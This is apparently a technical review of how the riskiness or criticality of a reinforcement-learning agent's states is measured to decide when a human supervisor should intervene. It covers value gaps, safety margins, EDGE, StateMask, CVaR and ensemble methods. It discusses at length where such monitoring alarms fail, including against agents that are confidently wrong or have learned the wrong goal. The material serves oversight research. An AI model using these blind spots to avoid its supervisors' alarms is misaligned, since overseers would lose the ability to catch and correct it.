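They tested how 72 participants responded to such lists in the table-tennis video game Pong. Some participants saw a correct list of critical situations, some saw a list with a deliberate error, and a comparison group saw only the program's win rate. Showing the program making a wrong move in a critical situation significantly reduced trust. Leaving out a critical situation did not significantly reduce trust, although participants who saw that list took control slightly more often. It is worrying that people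 had trouble noticing the omission even in such a simple game, because a riskiness alarm with the same error would fail to go off.

### Noise inflates the extremes

Errors in action values widen the gap even if overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. Riskiness uses the highest and lowest estimates, which are the most likely to rank where they do because of error.

Suppose all n actions have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of s. The true gap is zero, but the expected gap between the estimates is d₂(n) × s. SAS's *D2 Function*, a page of statistical software documentation, gives the formula for d₂:

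d₂(n) = ∫ [1 − (1 − Φ(x))ⁿ − Φ(x)ⁿ] dx

Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. The expression in brackets is the probability that x lies between the smallest and largest of n random draws. Integrating this probability over all real x gives the average distance between those two draws.

Factories use d₂ to monitor variation in their products, and the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* lists its values. The other columns below are calculated from those values.

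| Number of actions | Expected false gap | With errors of s = 5 points | Highest minus average, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13s | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.06s | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 3.08s | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 18 | 3.64s | 18.2 | 9.1 |

An Atari agent that can use every combination of joystick and button has 18 actions. If its value estimates had errors of 5 points, its measured riskiness would average 18 points even where every action was equally good. Huang and colleagues' measure halves this false gap because it subtracts the average value of the actions, in which the errors mostly cancel.

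Noise in the value estimates widens the gap less when one action is clearly disastrous than when all actions are harmless, so it makes dangerous and harmless states look more alike. With true values of (5, 5, 5, −20) and errors of 5 points, the lowest estimate nearly always belongs to the bad action. The average gap grows from 25 to about 29 only because the highest estimate is picked from several noisy ones. In a harmless state with four equally good actions, the average gap rises from 0 to about 10.

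Agents usually have less data about rare states, so errors there may be larger, and a harmless but unfamiliar state could score higher than a familiar dangerous one. A supervisor could compensate for errors that were equally large everywhere by raising the alarm threshold, but a higher threshold would not correct this ordering. Errors that affect all actions equally cancel when the worst action's value is subtracted from the best action's. A network's errors for different actions are unlikely to be fully independent, so the false gap may be smaller in practice than the table suggests.

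*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) considers how noise affects an agent's choices. Noise does the most harm when it is about as large as the true gap between two actions. If the gap is much larger than the noise, the agent will usually choose correctly. If it is much smaller, the agent may choose wrongly but loses little. Even then, noise can create a false gap that triggers an alarm and leads a supervisor to check unnecessarily.

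### Riskiness without action values

Some agents have no action values to subtract. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) lists the best-minus-worst and best-minus-average measures, but then uses the entropy of the policy because its method does not produce action values. For their StarCraft agent, Sequeira and Gervasio use the margin between the two highest action probabilities, stretched onto a scale from −1 to 1:

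R′ = 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1

The result usually resembles confidence, but it has been suggested as a possible way to identify states where one action is much worse than all the others. It is hard to see how it would do this, since the formula uses only the two highest probabilities.

Three states show what this substitute can miss. The table assumes that the agent's action values are correct and that its policy is a softmax of those values with temperature 1.

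| Quantity | Values (5, 5, 5, 5) | Values (5, 5, 5, −20) | Values (5, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiness from action values | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Probabilities | 0.25 each | 0.33 for three, almost 0 for one | 0.98 for one, 0.007 for three |
| Top-two margin | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Rescaled margin R′ | −1 | −1 | 0.95 |
| Confidence C | −1 | −0.58 | 0.83 |
| Highest minus lowest probability | 0 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
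| Log-probability gap | 0 | 25 | 5 |

With values of (5, 5, 5, −20), the margin is 0 because the two most likely actions are equally good. The substitute therefore gives this state the lowest possible riskiness, as if all four actions were safe. It gives nearly the highest possible score to the state with values (5, 0, 0, 0), where the agent can lose at most 5 points.

Using the least likely action instead of the second most likely helps only a little. Grushin and colleagues describe an earlier measure that subtracts the lowest probability from the highest. It separates the disaster state from the harmless one, but the disaster state still scores 0.33, while the state with a possible loss of 5 scores 0.97. Probabilities can't fall below zero, so once an action is very unlikely, making it worse barely changes the score. Grushin and colleagues add that a difference in probability does not indicate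 how severe a mistake's consequences would be.

### Recovering the value gap from probabilities

Logarithms remove this limit. *Inverse Policy Evaluation for Value-based Sequential Decision-making* (2020) describes the Boltzmann policy, another name for a softmax over action values. Taking the logarithm of such a policy gives

log π(a|s) = Q(s,a)/τ − log Z

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the same for every action, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

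log π(best|s) − log π(worst|s) = [Q(s,best) − Q(s,worst)]/τ

Multiplying the log-probability gap by the temperature therefore gives the value gap exactly. In the state with values (5, 5, 5, −20), the worst action's probability is about 5 in a trillion, and the log-probability gap is 25. An observer watching the agent would need about 200 billion visits to that state, on average, to see the worst action once, so the gap has to be calculated from the network's own outputs. Those outputs are only as good as the estimated values behind them.

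The method works only if the policy is a softmax of the action values at a known temperature, so it fails for an ε-greedy policy. With four actions and ε = 0.1, that policy's log-probability gap is always 3.6, whether the worst action loses one point or a thousand.

Policies trained directly on reward don't usually satisfy the condition either. If a policy-gradient agent chooses between two actions worth 1 and 0, with no reward for entropy, training keeps pushing the probability of the better action toward 1. The log-probability gap is 4.6 when that probability reaches 99% and 6.9 when it reaches 99.9%, but the value gap is still 1. The log-probability gap therefore depends partly on how long the agent has trained.

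Huang and colleagues note that, in practice, ordinary training can produce nearly deterministic policies, which make every state appear critical when criticality is measured from the policy. They therefore used soft actor-critic, which adds a reward for entropy. The best possible policy under this training is a softmax of action values that include the reward for future entropy as well as the task's own reward. Even then, they found action values more reliable than the policy for identifying critical states, partly because a policy can increase its entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment. For example, if a simulator clips large motor commands to a limit, many different commands have the same effect, and the policy can vary them freely.

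### Two alarms that fire at opposite moments

Deriving both signals from the same probabilities causes a deeper problem, because a confidence alarm goes off when the probabilities are spread out, while a riskiness alarm based on the top-two margin goes off when they are concentrated.

Suppose an agent has only two actions, and a supervisor uses the SRI toolkit's scales with zero as the threshold for both alarms. Confidence is below zero when the more likely action has a probability under 89%, and the substitute for riskiness is above zero when that probability is over 75%. At least one alarm is therefore always on, and both are on between 75% and 89%. The supervisor could choose stricter thresholds to keep both alarms off in the middle of the range, but the confidence alarm would still turn on when the probability is low and the riskiness alarm when it is high.

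The same conflict can arise with action values. Clouse treated a small gap as a sign that a learner was unsure and should ask for help, while Torrey and Taylor treated a large gap as a sign that advice would matter. Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, tested both ideas on a program learning to play Pac-Man. The student could ask for a trained teacher's attention under one of several rules:

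- Under "Ask Important", it asked when the gap between its own highest and lowest action values was above 50.
- Under "Ask Uncertain", it asked when that gap was below 30.

No state could trigger both rules, and a gap between 30 and 50 triggered neither. In the main comparison, the teacher then used its own action values to decide whether the state was important. It stepped in only if the state was important and the student was about to choose a different action than the teacher would.

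The student that asked in important states learned about as well as one under constant supervision, and it needed the teacher's attention in about 64,700 states instead of 72,400. Asking at random half the time was less effective and took more attention. The rule based on uncertainty did significantly worse than asking at random because it rarely picked out important states. As Amir and colleagues observe, a small gap may mean the student is unsure, but it may also mean no available action would do much harm.

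"Ask Important" also raised many false alarms because the student's value estimates were noisy. The teacher could dismiss them because it had better estimates, but a human supervisor without such estimates would find that harder. Amir and colleagues' results come from a game in which one wrong turn can end the episode. They expect riskiness to be less useful in tasks with few irreversible mistakes, such as mapping unknown territory, where they think uncertainty and unfamiliarity would probably be better guides.

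### Knowledge and stakes

The supervisor's two questions, about the agent's knowledge and about the stakes, give four situations:

| | Little at stake | Much at stake |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent knows what to do** | Probabilities may be spread across equally good actions. No need to step in. | Probabilities concentrate on a good action. Stepping in may make things worse. |
| **Agent does not know what to do** | Probabilities may be spread or concentrated. A mistake costs little. | Probabilities may be spread, or concentrated on a bad action. The supervisor should step in. |

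An agent's probabilities alone aren't enough to tell which cell a situation belongs in. An even split may come from a skilled agent choosing between four equally good actions, or from an untrained agent that hasn't learned that one of the four is disastrous. A probability of 98% may come from a robot that has correctly learned to drive straight beside the drop, or from the CoinRun agent that confidently ran past the coin.

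*Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* cites videos in which different successful policies agree at critical points and diverge in less important states. Disagreement among skilled agents can therefore indicate that little is at stake. But a beginner's choices may vary just as much at a critical point, so when an agent's skill is unknown, varied choices could occur whether the stakes are high or low.

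If the policy is a softmax of action values, its log-probabilities reveal the full estimated gap between the best and worst actions. They help choose the column if the estimates are good, but even perfect access to the policy doesn't show whether they are. An agent that wrongly values a disastrous action at 5 can produce the same probabilities as an agent facing an action that really is worth 5, so telling them apart takes information from outside the policy.

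Under Amir and colleagues' most successful rule, the teacher watched the student constantly. It judged the stakes from its own action values, and judged the student's knowledge by checking whether the student's intended action matched its own. After 200 training games with this teacher, students scored 3,056 points on average, compared with 2,688 under the next best rule. But the rule requires a teacher that already plays well, so it can't be used to supervise an agent on a task that no available program or person has mastered.

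### Riskiness as a guide to exploration

Researchers at Airbus have used riskiness during training instead of as a warning afterwards. *Explain to Gain* (Quintana-Amate, Stevens and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper printed in 2026, extends Sequeira and Gervasio's approach so that riskiness and other signals adjust the learning algorithm's settings. The researchers tested this on two simple tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a simulated taxi. According to an account of the research published by the IET, a British engineering institution, the best versions learned faster and more consistently than an agent whose exploration followed a fixed schedule. However, some combinations of signals did not help, and the best choice depended on the task and the algorithm. The agent also sometimes reacted too quickly, which made its results more variable.

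In the pole-balancing task, where riskiness controlled the reward for entropy, exploration rose and fell in waves. The IET explanation is that the agent was responding to its own uncertainty, but a feedback loop may be a simpler explanation. The agent used PPO, which doesn't learn action values, so its riskiness score may have come from the gap between its action probabilities. If so, a strong preference for one action would raise the score and increase exploration, which would weaken the preference and lower the score again. This loop could produce waves even if the agent were never in danger.

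## Checking riskiness against measured losses

Riskiness comes from the same network whose judgment is in question, but researchers can check it in a simulator by forcing the agent to act badly and measuring how much reward it loses. Grushin, Woods and colleagues outlined this idea in the two-page *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and Grushin and colleagues developed it in full in a longer 2024 paper. They wanted to tell when an autonomous truck or drone should call for human oversight.

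Earlier tests of similar measures usually disturbed the agent at the moments with the highest scores and checked whether its reward fell. Grushin and colleagues object that such tests can expose false alarms but tend to miss dangers the measure overlooked, because they leave out moments with low scores.

### True criticality

True criticality is the expected loss when random actions replace the agent's next n actions, starting at step t:

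c(t, n) = E[G if the agent follows its policy] − E[G if it takes n random actions first]

G is the discounted return from step t onwards. Each random action is equally likely to be any of the available ones, including the one the agent would have chosen. After n steps, the agent goes back to its policy.

When the corridor robot that always drives forward is in the lane beside the drop, three steps from the dock, its return is −2.71. If it first takes one random action, it is equally likely to move forward, toward the wall, back or over the edge, and its average return is −27.56. True criticality for n = 1 is the difference, 24.9 points. Riskiness in the same spot is 97 because it is based on the worst action instead of a random one.

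For a video game, the return after random actions has to come from simulation:

1. Run the agent up to step t and save the state of the game.
2. Let the agent continue under its own policy and add up the discounted reward.
3. Go back to the saved state, replace the next n actions with random ones, let the agent resume, and add up the reward again.
4. Repeat the previous step with fresh random actions and average the results.
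5. Subtract that average from the reward the agent earned undisturbed.

With four actions and n = 16, there are about 4.3 billion possible action sequences, too many to try. Grushin and colleagues instead run at least ten trials and stop when they are 95% confident that the average is within 0.2 of its true value. They also end each run after 459 steps because, with a discount factor of 0.99, later steps carry only 1% of the total weight.

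The procedure assumes that the game is deterministic and that the researcher can save its state. If the game involves chance, the researcher also has to average over several undisturbed runs. If the state can't be saved, a deterministic game can be replayed from the start, but the method fails for a game that involves chance and can't be saved.

Replacing the agent's action with its worst one, which might be a stricter test, would rely on the agent's policy to identify that action, and the policy may be wrong. Grushin and colleagues also considered the variance of the return under random actions, and they give an example in which it misleads. Suppose the agent's choice out of 21 actions earns 100 and the other 20 each lose 100. The variance is 1,814. If the 21 actions instead earn −100, −90 and so on up to 100, the variance doubles to 3,667, although a random action reduces the agent's return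 by only about half as much on average.

These trials can't run while the agent is working. Assessing a single moment takes ten trials for each of six values of n, at up to 459 steps a trial, for a total of up to 27,540 simulated steps. A physical robot also can't return to a saved state.

### From a proxy to a safety margin

A live warning therefore needs a substitute that is quick to compute, which Grushin and colleagues call proxy criticality. They use the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action values, or between its highest and lowest log-probabilities if it has no action values. Either gap only has to rise, on the whole, when true criticality rises. It doesn't have to be accurate, because the size of the loss comes from measurement.

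To link the proxy to the true criticality, they ran 1,000 games for each agent, picked one moment per game, and recorded both for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They chose half the moments at random and the other half to cover the range of proxy values evenly, because most moments have a low proxy. They smoothed the points into a density plot and, for each n, drew a curve above about 95% of the measured losses at each proxy value. Where a curve dipped as the proxy rose, they flattened the dip, which can only make the result more cautious.

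The safety margin is the largest number of random actions for which the curve stays within a loss the supervisor will accept. The following losses are invented to show how the lookup works:

| Random actions | Proxy = 1 | Proxy = 3 | Proxy = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

A supervisor who can accept a loss of 1 point gets margins of 8, 4 and 1. With a limit of 0.5 points, the margins are 4, 2 and 0, and a margin of 0 means that even one random action might lose more than 0.5 points. During operation, the agent computes its proxy and looks up the margin, which takes almost no time.

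A margin is easier to act on than a riskiness of 97 or a log-probability gap of 6, but it limits only the average loss. The robot beside the drop loses 24.9 points on average from one random action, so a supervisor who accepts a loss of 30 would see a true margin of at least 1, even though that action sends the robot over the edge one time in four.

The table is also specific to one agent in one environment, so a retrained agent would need new data. Collecting the data for two games and two agents took about a week on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

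### Pong and Beamrider

Grushin and colleagues tested the method on Pong and on Beamrider, a game in which the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemy ships. For each game, they trained one agent with APE-X, a relative of DQN that provides action values, and another with A3C, an actor-critic method that provides action probabilities. The Pong agents played almost perfectly, and the Beamrider agents played at an intermediate level.

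The link between proxy and true criticality was weak. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, a single random action rarely caused much loss unless the proxy was above 5, and even then many measured losses were about zero. For the A3C agent in Pong, proxy values between 4 and 8 understated the true criticality. That agent won nearly every point, so an agent's skill does not guarantee a good proxy.

The 95th-percentile curves were much more accurate. Grushin and colleagues rebuilt them from 760 of the data points and checked them against 200 others. The curves were intended to leave 5% of losses above them. Across 24 combinations of game, agent and n, the actual share ranged from 0%, which is overly cautious, to 7%. The 2-point overshoot is unremarkable, because with 200 test points chance alone produces errors of about 1.5 points.

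This is good evidence that the curves are right on average for the conditions that produced them. It is weaker evidence for the most alarming moments, when the proxy is high, because a curve could be too low there without much effect on the success rate over all 200 points. The researchers also removed the 5% of data points with the highest proxy values before drawing the curves, because measurements there were sparse.

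To test whether margins shrink before a disaster, the researchers recorded the agent's margins as it approached death in 100 games of Beamrider. The Pong agents lost too few points for a similar test. The table shows the average margins.

| Agent | Accepted loss | 4 steps before death | 2 steps before | 1 step before | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
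| APE-X | 1.0 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| A3C | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |

The A3C agent's margins were already far below average four steps before death. The APE-X agent's margins were still typical at that point and fell clearly only in the last two steps.

The proxy was in the top 5% of its values one step before 47% of the A3C agent's deaths and 22% of the APE-X agent's. An alarm that went off at random 5% of the time would catch 5% of deaths, so the proxy did about nine times better than chance for A3C and four times better for APE-X. It still missed more than half of the A3C agent's deaths and nearly four in five of the APE-X agent's.

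The experiment doesn't establish the stronger claim in the 2024 paper's abstract, that supervising just 5% of decisions could potentially prevent roughly half of the A3C agent's errors. Nobody intervened in any of the games, so it is unknown how many ships a better action could still have saved once an alarm was raised. One step of an Atari game also lasts only a fraction of a second, too short for a person to notice an alarm and take over. Grushin and colleagues list a study with human operators as future work, along with tests of whether margins carry over from simulator to reality and whether they shrink under attack.

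Two details of the data are further reasons for caution. The researchers never sampled the last 32 steps of a game when they built the curves, so the margins just before death are based on measurements from earlier situations, which may have differed. Also, the A3C agent's margin two steps before death was identical in all 100 games. The coarse scale of margins may explain this. But both games are deterministic, and if the agent died in only a few distinct ways, the 100 deaths provide far fewer than 100 independent tests.

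### When the agent is already acting badly

A more basic problem, which Grushin and colleagues acknowledge, is that true criticality measures what the agent would lose by abandoning its policy. If the policy is about to destroy the ship, the agent would lose little by abandoning it, so true criticality is low when the agent most needs a supervisor.

Suppose a second robot in the corridor drives well in the wall lane but always steers over the edge when it is in the lane beside the drop. Both robots are beside the drop, three steps from the dock.

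| | Robot that drives forward | Robot that steers over the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Return under its own policy | −2.71 | −100 |
| Average return after one random action | −27.56 | −71.36 |
| True criticality, n = 1 | 24.9 | −28.6 |

A random action helps the second robot, because one time in four the robot moves to the wall lane and then docks safely. No other action is worse than the one it is about to take, so its true safety margin is unlimited.

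The researchers reply that the proxy usually stays high even when true criticality is low. The network learned its action values and probabilities from many similar situations, and in most of them the choice mattered and the agent chose well. The gap between its best and worst actions should therefore still be large when the agent makes a fatal mistake in such a situation. The resulting warning is useful, even though the definition counts it as a false alarm.

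The Beamrider deaths partly support this reply. The proxy was high before deaths far more often than chance would explain, but "usually" is too strong for an agent whose proxy reached its top 5% before only 22% of deaths. A high proxy also doesn't prove that the last action was the mistake, because the agent may have made the death unavoidable several steps earlier.

The reply also depends on fatal mistakes being exceptions, because the curves come from losses measured under the agent's own policy. If the agent acts badly in most of the states where its gap is large, random actions add little loss there, and the curves assign wide margins to large gaps. The method is therefore reasonable for an agent that is generally sound and errs occasionally, but not for one that has learned the wrong goal. A proxy that predicted true criticality perfectly would give no warning about the second robot,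 so future work that makes the proxy more accurate could make it a worse alarm.

Grushin and colleagues considered comparing random actions with an optimal policy instead of the agent's own, but rejected this because someone would first have to find an optimal policy. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach and calls a state critical if changing the policy there would bring a large gain. In its test task, an agent walks to a key, picks it up, walks to a door and opens it. The method flagged the obvious moments and also some early steps on the way to the key, because the agent's policy was faulty at those steps. In the corridor, switching to the best policy gains nothing for the first robot and 97 points for the second, which puts the robots in the order a supervisor would want. The method requires a better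 policy to compare with, either a known good one or one that a language model has improved.

### Learning which steps decide the outcome

Other researchers train a separate model to find decisive moments. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) does this using only recorded games, without access to the agent's network. The model takes a whole game as input and predicts the result. Its last stage is a weighted sum over time steps, and the weights show which steps mattered to the prediction.

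To check EDGE, the researchers found the longest unbroken run of steps that it had marked as most important, replayed the game to the start of that run and substituted random actions. The score is higher when a shorter run causes a larger change in the result. EDGE scored better than the alternatives on all three main games. In a separate test, the researchers made a Pong agent act randomly at the 30 steps that EDGE most often marked as important. The agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 30 points when the next best method chose the steps.

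EDGE needs the finished game, so it can't warn anyone during play. Also, a step that helps predict the result may not have caused it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues think the agent was caught out of position, which would mean the mistake came earlier.

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies important states by learning directly from random actions instead of using prediction. It trains a second network that takes the current state and decides whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. The network is trained to do this as often as possible while keeping the total reward the same, and the important states are those where it does not replace the agent's action. Because the network needs only the current state, it could in principle run live, unlike EDGE, but *StateMask* does not test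 it as an alarm.

Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with EDGE and with two measures based on the agent's value function. One of these, the action-value gap, subtracts the average action value from the highest. StateMask had the best scores in every game. When random actions replaced the 10% of steps that each method rated most important, the Pong agent's win rate fell by 85 points with StateMask, 63 with EDGE and 36 with the action-value gap. In StarCraft II, the drops were closer, at 83 points with StateMask and 72 with the action-value gap. Cheng and colleagues suggest that value functions give similar numbers to neighbouring states, which makes the decisive moment harder to identify. The comparison favours StateMask, because its training and the test both insert random actions.

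Cheng and colleagues found it much easier to identify where an agent could be made to fail than to improve the agent. When they retrained agents from the critical points of recorded games, the Pong agent's win rate rose by less than 2 percentage points, and the largest gain among the four games in their main results was 2.4. An agent whose win rate can fall by 85 percentage points must already have won at least 85% of its games, so there was limited room to improve. The small gains also fit the problem with true criticality, because the steps where random actions do the most damage are often steps where the agent was already playing well.

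The bad-policy problem also affects these learned measures. StateMask penalises any change in total reward, up or down, so a state where random actions raise the reward can still count as important. But Cheng and colleagues note that if random actions raise the reward in one state and lower it in another during the same game, the two changes may cancel out, leaving neither state marked as important.

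*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a simpler successor to StateMask, gives up some of this protection. It trains the second network to maximise reward, with a bonus for every action the network randomises. RICE explicitly assumes that, in every state, a random action is on average no better than following the agent's policy. For the robot that steers over the edge, a random action is on average 28.6 points better. The network would therefore gain both reward and bonus by randomising there, and would rate the state as unimportant. RICE trains faster than StateMask and matches its scores on the agents tested. But StateMask also tested an objective that simply maximised reward, and it did worse than StateMask's own objective on poorly trained agents, which most need supervision.

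*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups EDGE with other methods that identify important time steps, states or actions. Some of these methods, including EDGE, learn a model beforehand, while others use the environment directly.

### What replaces the agent's action

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly used critical states to improve training, and has changed what "critical" means. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. At each of 294 states from 70 questions, they sampled several actions from the agent's own policy, let the agent finish deterministically after each one, and measured how much the final reward varied. The choice of action had almost no effect on the reward in more than half the states. It had a large effect in about 10%, where the reward's standard deviation was above 0.4.

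High-criticality states also had higher entropy, with a reported effect size equivalent to an AUROC of 0.71 for identifying these states by their entropy. Low confidence is therefore a sign of criticality here, whereas for Grushin and colleagues the sign is a large log-probability gap, which usually goes with high confidence.

The two results don't conflict, because the replacement actions differ. If a policy puts nearly all its probability on one action, drawing again gives the same action and the same result. The corridor robot at a temperature of 0.2 almost never chooses the drop, so its return beside the drop varies by only about 0.1 points under the *CARL* measure, while true criticality there is 24.9. Some of the link between entropy and criticality therefore follows from how the *CARL* measure is defined, and a confidently wrong agent would score near zero on it.

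*Drowning in Routine* (2026) formalizes the same choice by calling a state routine if every action the policy might take leads to the same distribution of returns. A state can therefore be routine even if an action the agent never takes would be disastrous. This definition is sensible for deciding which steps to learn from, but a supervisor also worries about what the agent might do after a fault or in unfamiliar conditions. The definition in *Critical-State RL* (2026) is even further from a warning sign, because it requires feedback on the agent's choice within a few turns.

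A robot's likely mistakes are small errors of aim, which random actions and fresh draws from the policy may not resemble. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* trains an adversary to add the most damaging small error to each movement, and scores a state by how much that error raises the estimated chance of failure. The worst case therefore covers only small errors in the action, not every available action. In a hammering task, the score peaked while the gripper was lining up with the handle, before it touched anything. The variance of the action values and the gap between the best and average values both peaked later, during contact.

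The paper then reports on new policies trained with more weight on high-scoring states. Their average success over four simulated tasks was 61.5%, compared with 48.5% for ordinary training, 49.2% with weights based on the variance and 46.0% with weights based on the value gap. On a real robot arm, success rose from 56% to 76% in stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% in hanging a roll of tape, with 25 attempts per policy. These results suggest that the value gap is a poor guide to where precision matters in such tasks, though the experiments tested it as a training weight, not as an alarm.

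## Worst cases over chance, over models and over disturbances

Riskiness measures what an agent would lose by choosing badly. But an agent can take the action with the highest estimated value and still do badly, because it was unlucky, the estimate was wrong or it misread its surroundings. Researchers have developed a separate worst-case estimate for each.

| Worst case over | What varies | Example in the corridor |
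|---|---|---|
| Actions (riskiness) | Which action the agent takes | The robot turns toward the drop |
| Chance | How the chosen action turns out | A wheel slips on a floor that was slippery in training too |
| Models | Which of several trained networks is right | Some networks rate an unfamiliar ramp as safe and others don't |
| Disturbances | What the agent observes, within a set limit | The sensor reports the wrong lane |

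### Chance

Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole spread of an action's returns instead of only their average. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bellemare, Dabney and Munos argued in 2017 that this spread is fundamental to reinforcement learning, not just a tool for avoiding risk. If Z(s,a) is the random return from an action, then

Z(s,a) = r + γZ(s′,a′)

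where the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution. The action value Q(s,a) is the mean of Z(s,a).

Many of these methods learn quantiles. An action's return falls below its 10% quantile 10% of the time. Training penalises an estimate of this quantile nine times as heavily for being too high as for being too low by the same amount, so the estimate settles where one outcome in ten falls below it. An implicit quantile network takes the percentage as an extra input, so it can estimate any quantile.

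Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the quantiles from 0 up to a chosen fraction. Suppose one action returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05, and another always returns 4. The first action has the higher mean, 4.5. But half of its worst 10% of outcomes are −100 and the other half are 10, so its CVaR at 10% is −45, while the second action's is 4. Riskiness in this state is only 0.5, the difference between the two means, so a riskiness alarm would miss the possible loss of 100.

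The result depends on the fraction. For the first action, CVaR is −100 at 5% and −1 at 50%, and it exceeds 4 only at fractions above 92%. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows the same effect in a trained agent. In a grid with a safe exit and a high-risk exit that is better on average, the agent took the high-risk exit more often as the fraction increased.

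A fraction chosen for a whole run also changes from step to step. In a worked example from *Beyond CVaR* (2025), the worst 40% of outcomes at the start correspond to the worst 50% in one later state and the worst 25% in another. An alarm that uses the worst 10% at every step therefore doesn't measure the worst 10% of runs.

Training an agent to avoid risk can reduce losses but also lower its average return. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that plans spacecraft inspections and is penalized for variance instead of CVaR. The share of missions that ended in a loss fell from 12.9% to 7.5%, and the worst of 12,000 results improved from −22.6 to −14.8, but the average return fell by about a quarter.

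CVaR relies on the lowest quantiles, which are hard to learn. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a limited set of quantiles for the next state is not enough to calculate the current state's quantiles exactly. The errors build up from step to step, and the estimated distribution can shrink toward its mean. The paper demonstrates this with a chain of four states that has a random reward only at the end, centred on either −2 or 2. The first state should have the same two-peaked distribution, slightly shrunk by discounting, but the standard method's estimate lost some of its spread.

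Their remedy lowers the targets for low quantiles and raises those for high ones by matching amounts, which leaves the average unchanged. It improved results in risk-sensitive navigation and Atari games. But the correction for each quantile is the same size in every state, so it adds no information about which states are dangerous. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that researchers still understand little about how much learned quantiles vary with the data.

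Even a perfectly learned distribution covers only the randomness the agent met in training. If an agent has tried the gamble above 20 times, there is a 36% chance that it has never lost 100. It would then predict a return of 10 with certainty, and its CVaR would be 10 at every fraction. The corridor robot trained on a dry floor would predict no spread in returns for driving forward beside the drop, even on oil.

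Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, used the spread of predicted returns as a warning while the agent was acting. Their agent drives a simulated car through intersections where something blocks its view of the traffic. A fixed backup policy takes over if the variance of the predicted returns exceeds a threshold. It also takes over if disagreement among several networks exceeds a second threshold. The paper reports that the predicted spread let the agent balance risk against travel time, and that the disagreement helped it identify situations it had not trained for.

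Variance is a cruder warning than CVaR because it rises with unusually high returns as well as unusually low ones. An action that returns −1 with probability 0.95 and 109 with probability 0.05 has the same mean and variance as the gamble, but its CVaR at 10% is −1, while the gamble's is −45. Both measures need a critic that predicts distributions. The computation per step grows with the number of quantiles the agent samples, and Hoel and colleagues' method multiplies it by the number of networks. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) also uses one learned distribution both to train a four-legged robot on CVaR and to estimate the robot's current level of risk.

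### Models

An agent can also guard against errors in its own estimates. A common method is to train several networks from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as a sign of missing knowledge, although disagreement may not reliably indicate unfamiliarity. This method would not help the corridor robot on oil if its only input is its position, because every network would receive the same input as on a dry floor.

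A pessimistic value is the average of the networks' estimates minus a multiple κ of their spread:

pessimistic value = mean − κ × standard deviation

Suppose three networks value one action at 5, 6 and 7, and a second action at 1, 8 and 12. The second has the higher mean, 7 against 6, but its standard deviation is 4.5 against 0.8. With κ = 1, the pessimistic values are 5.2 for the first action and 2.5 for the second, so the agent takes the first.

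Another method, SAC-N, uses the lowest of its networks' estimates. If the networks' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest of 10 estimates is on average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 50 is 2.2 below. Adding networks therefore makes the agent more pessimistic even if they contribute no new information.

Choosing κ is difficult because a spread of 2 points may be large in one task and trivial in another. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, tries to solve this with conformal prediction, a way of setting error limits from held-out data. The setting is offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from fixed records and can't try out its guesses. The scaling works as follows:

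1. Set aside 20% of the records.
2. For each of these records, measure how far the estimated state value V(s) is from r + γV(s′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state.
3. Find the threshold that 90% of these errors stay below.
4. Divide the networks' spread in each state by that threshold.

A spread of 2 points scales to 0.5 if the threshold is 4 points, and to 4 if the threshold is half a point. As the scaled spread rises past 1, UNIQ moves from an optimistic estimate of the state's value toward the plain average. UNIQ can also subtract κ times the unscaled spread from its training targets.

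Conformal prediction guarantees that the error on a new record drawn the same way will stay within the threshold about 90% of the time. The guarantee covers prediction errors, not disagreement between networks. Upadhyay calls the division a global rescaling with no guarantee for individual states.

On nine simulated walking and running tasks, UNIQ scored 85.2 on average, compared with 81.6 for the method it builds on and 92.9 for EDAC, which uses a much larger ensemble. The evidence that the conformal step caused the improvement is weak. On one hopping task, the full method scored 59.3 with κ = 0, while the version without conformal scaling scored 16.1 with κ = 1. With scaling and κ = 1, the score was 13.7, so the drop seems to come from subtracting the spread, not from removing the scaling.

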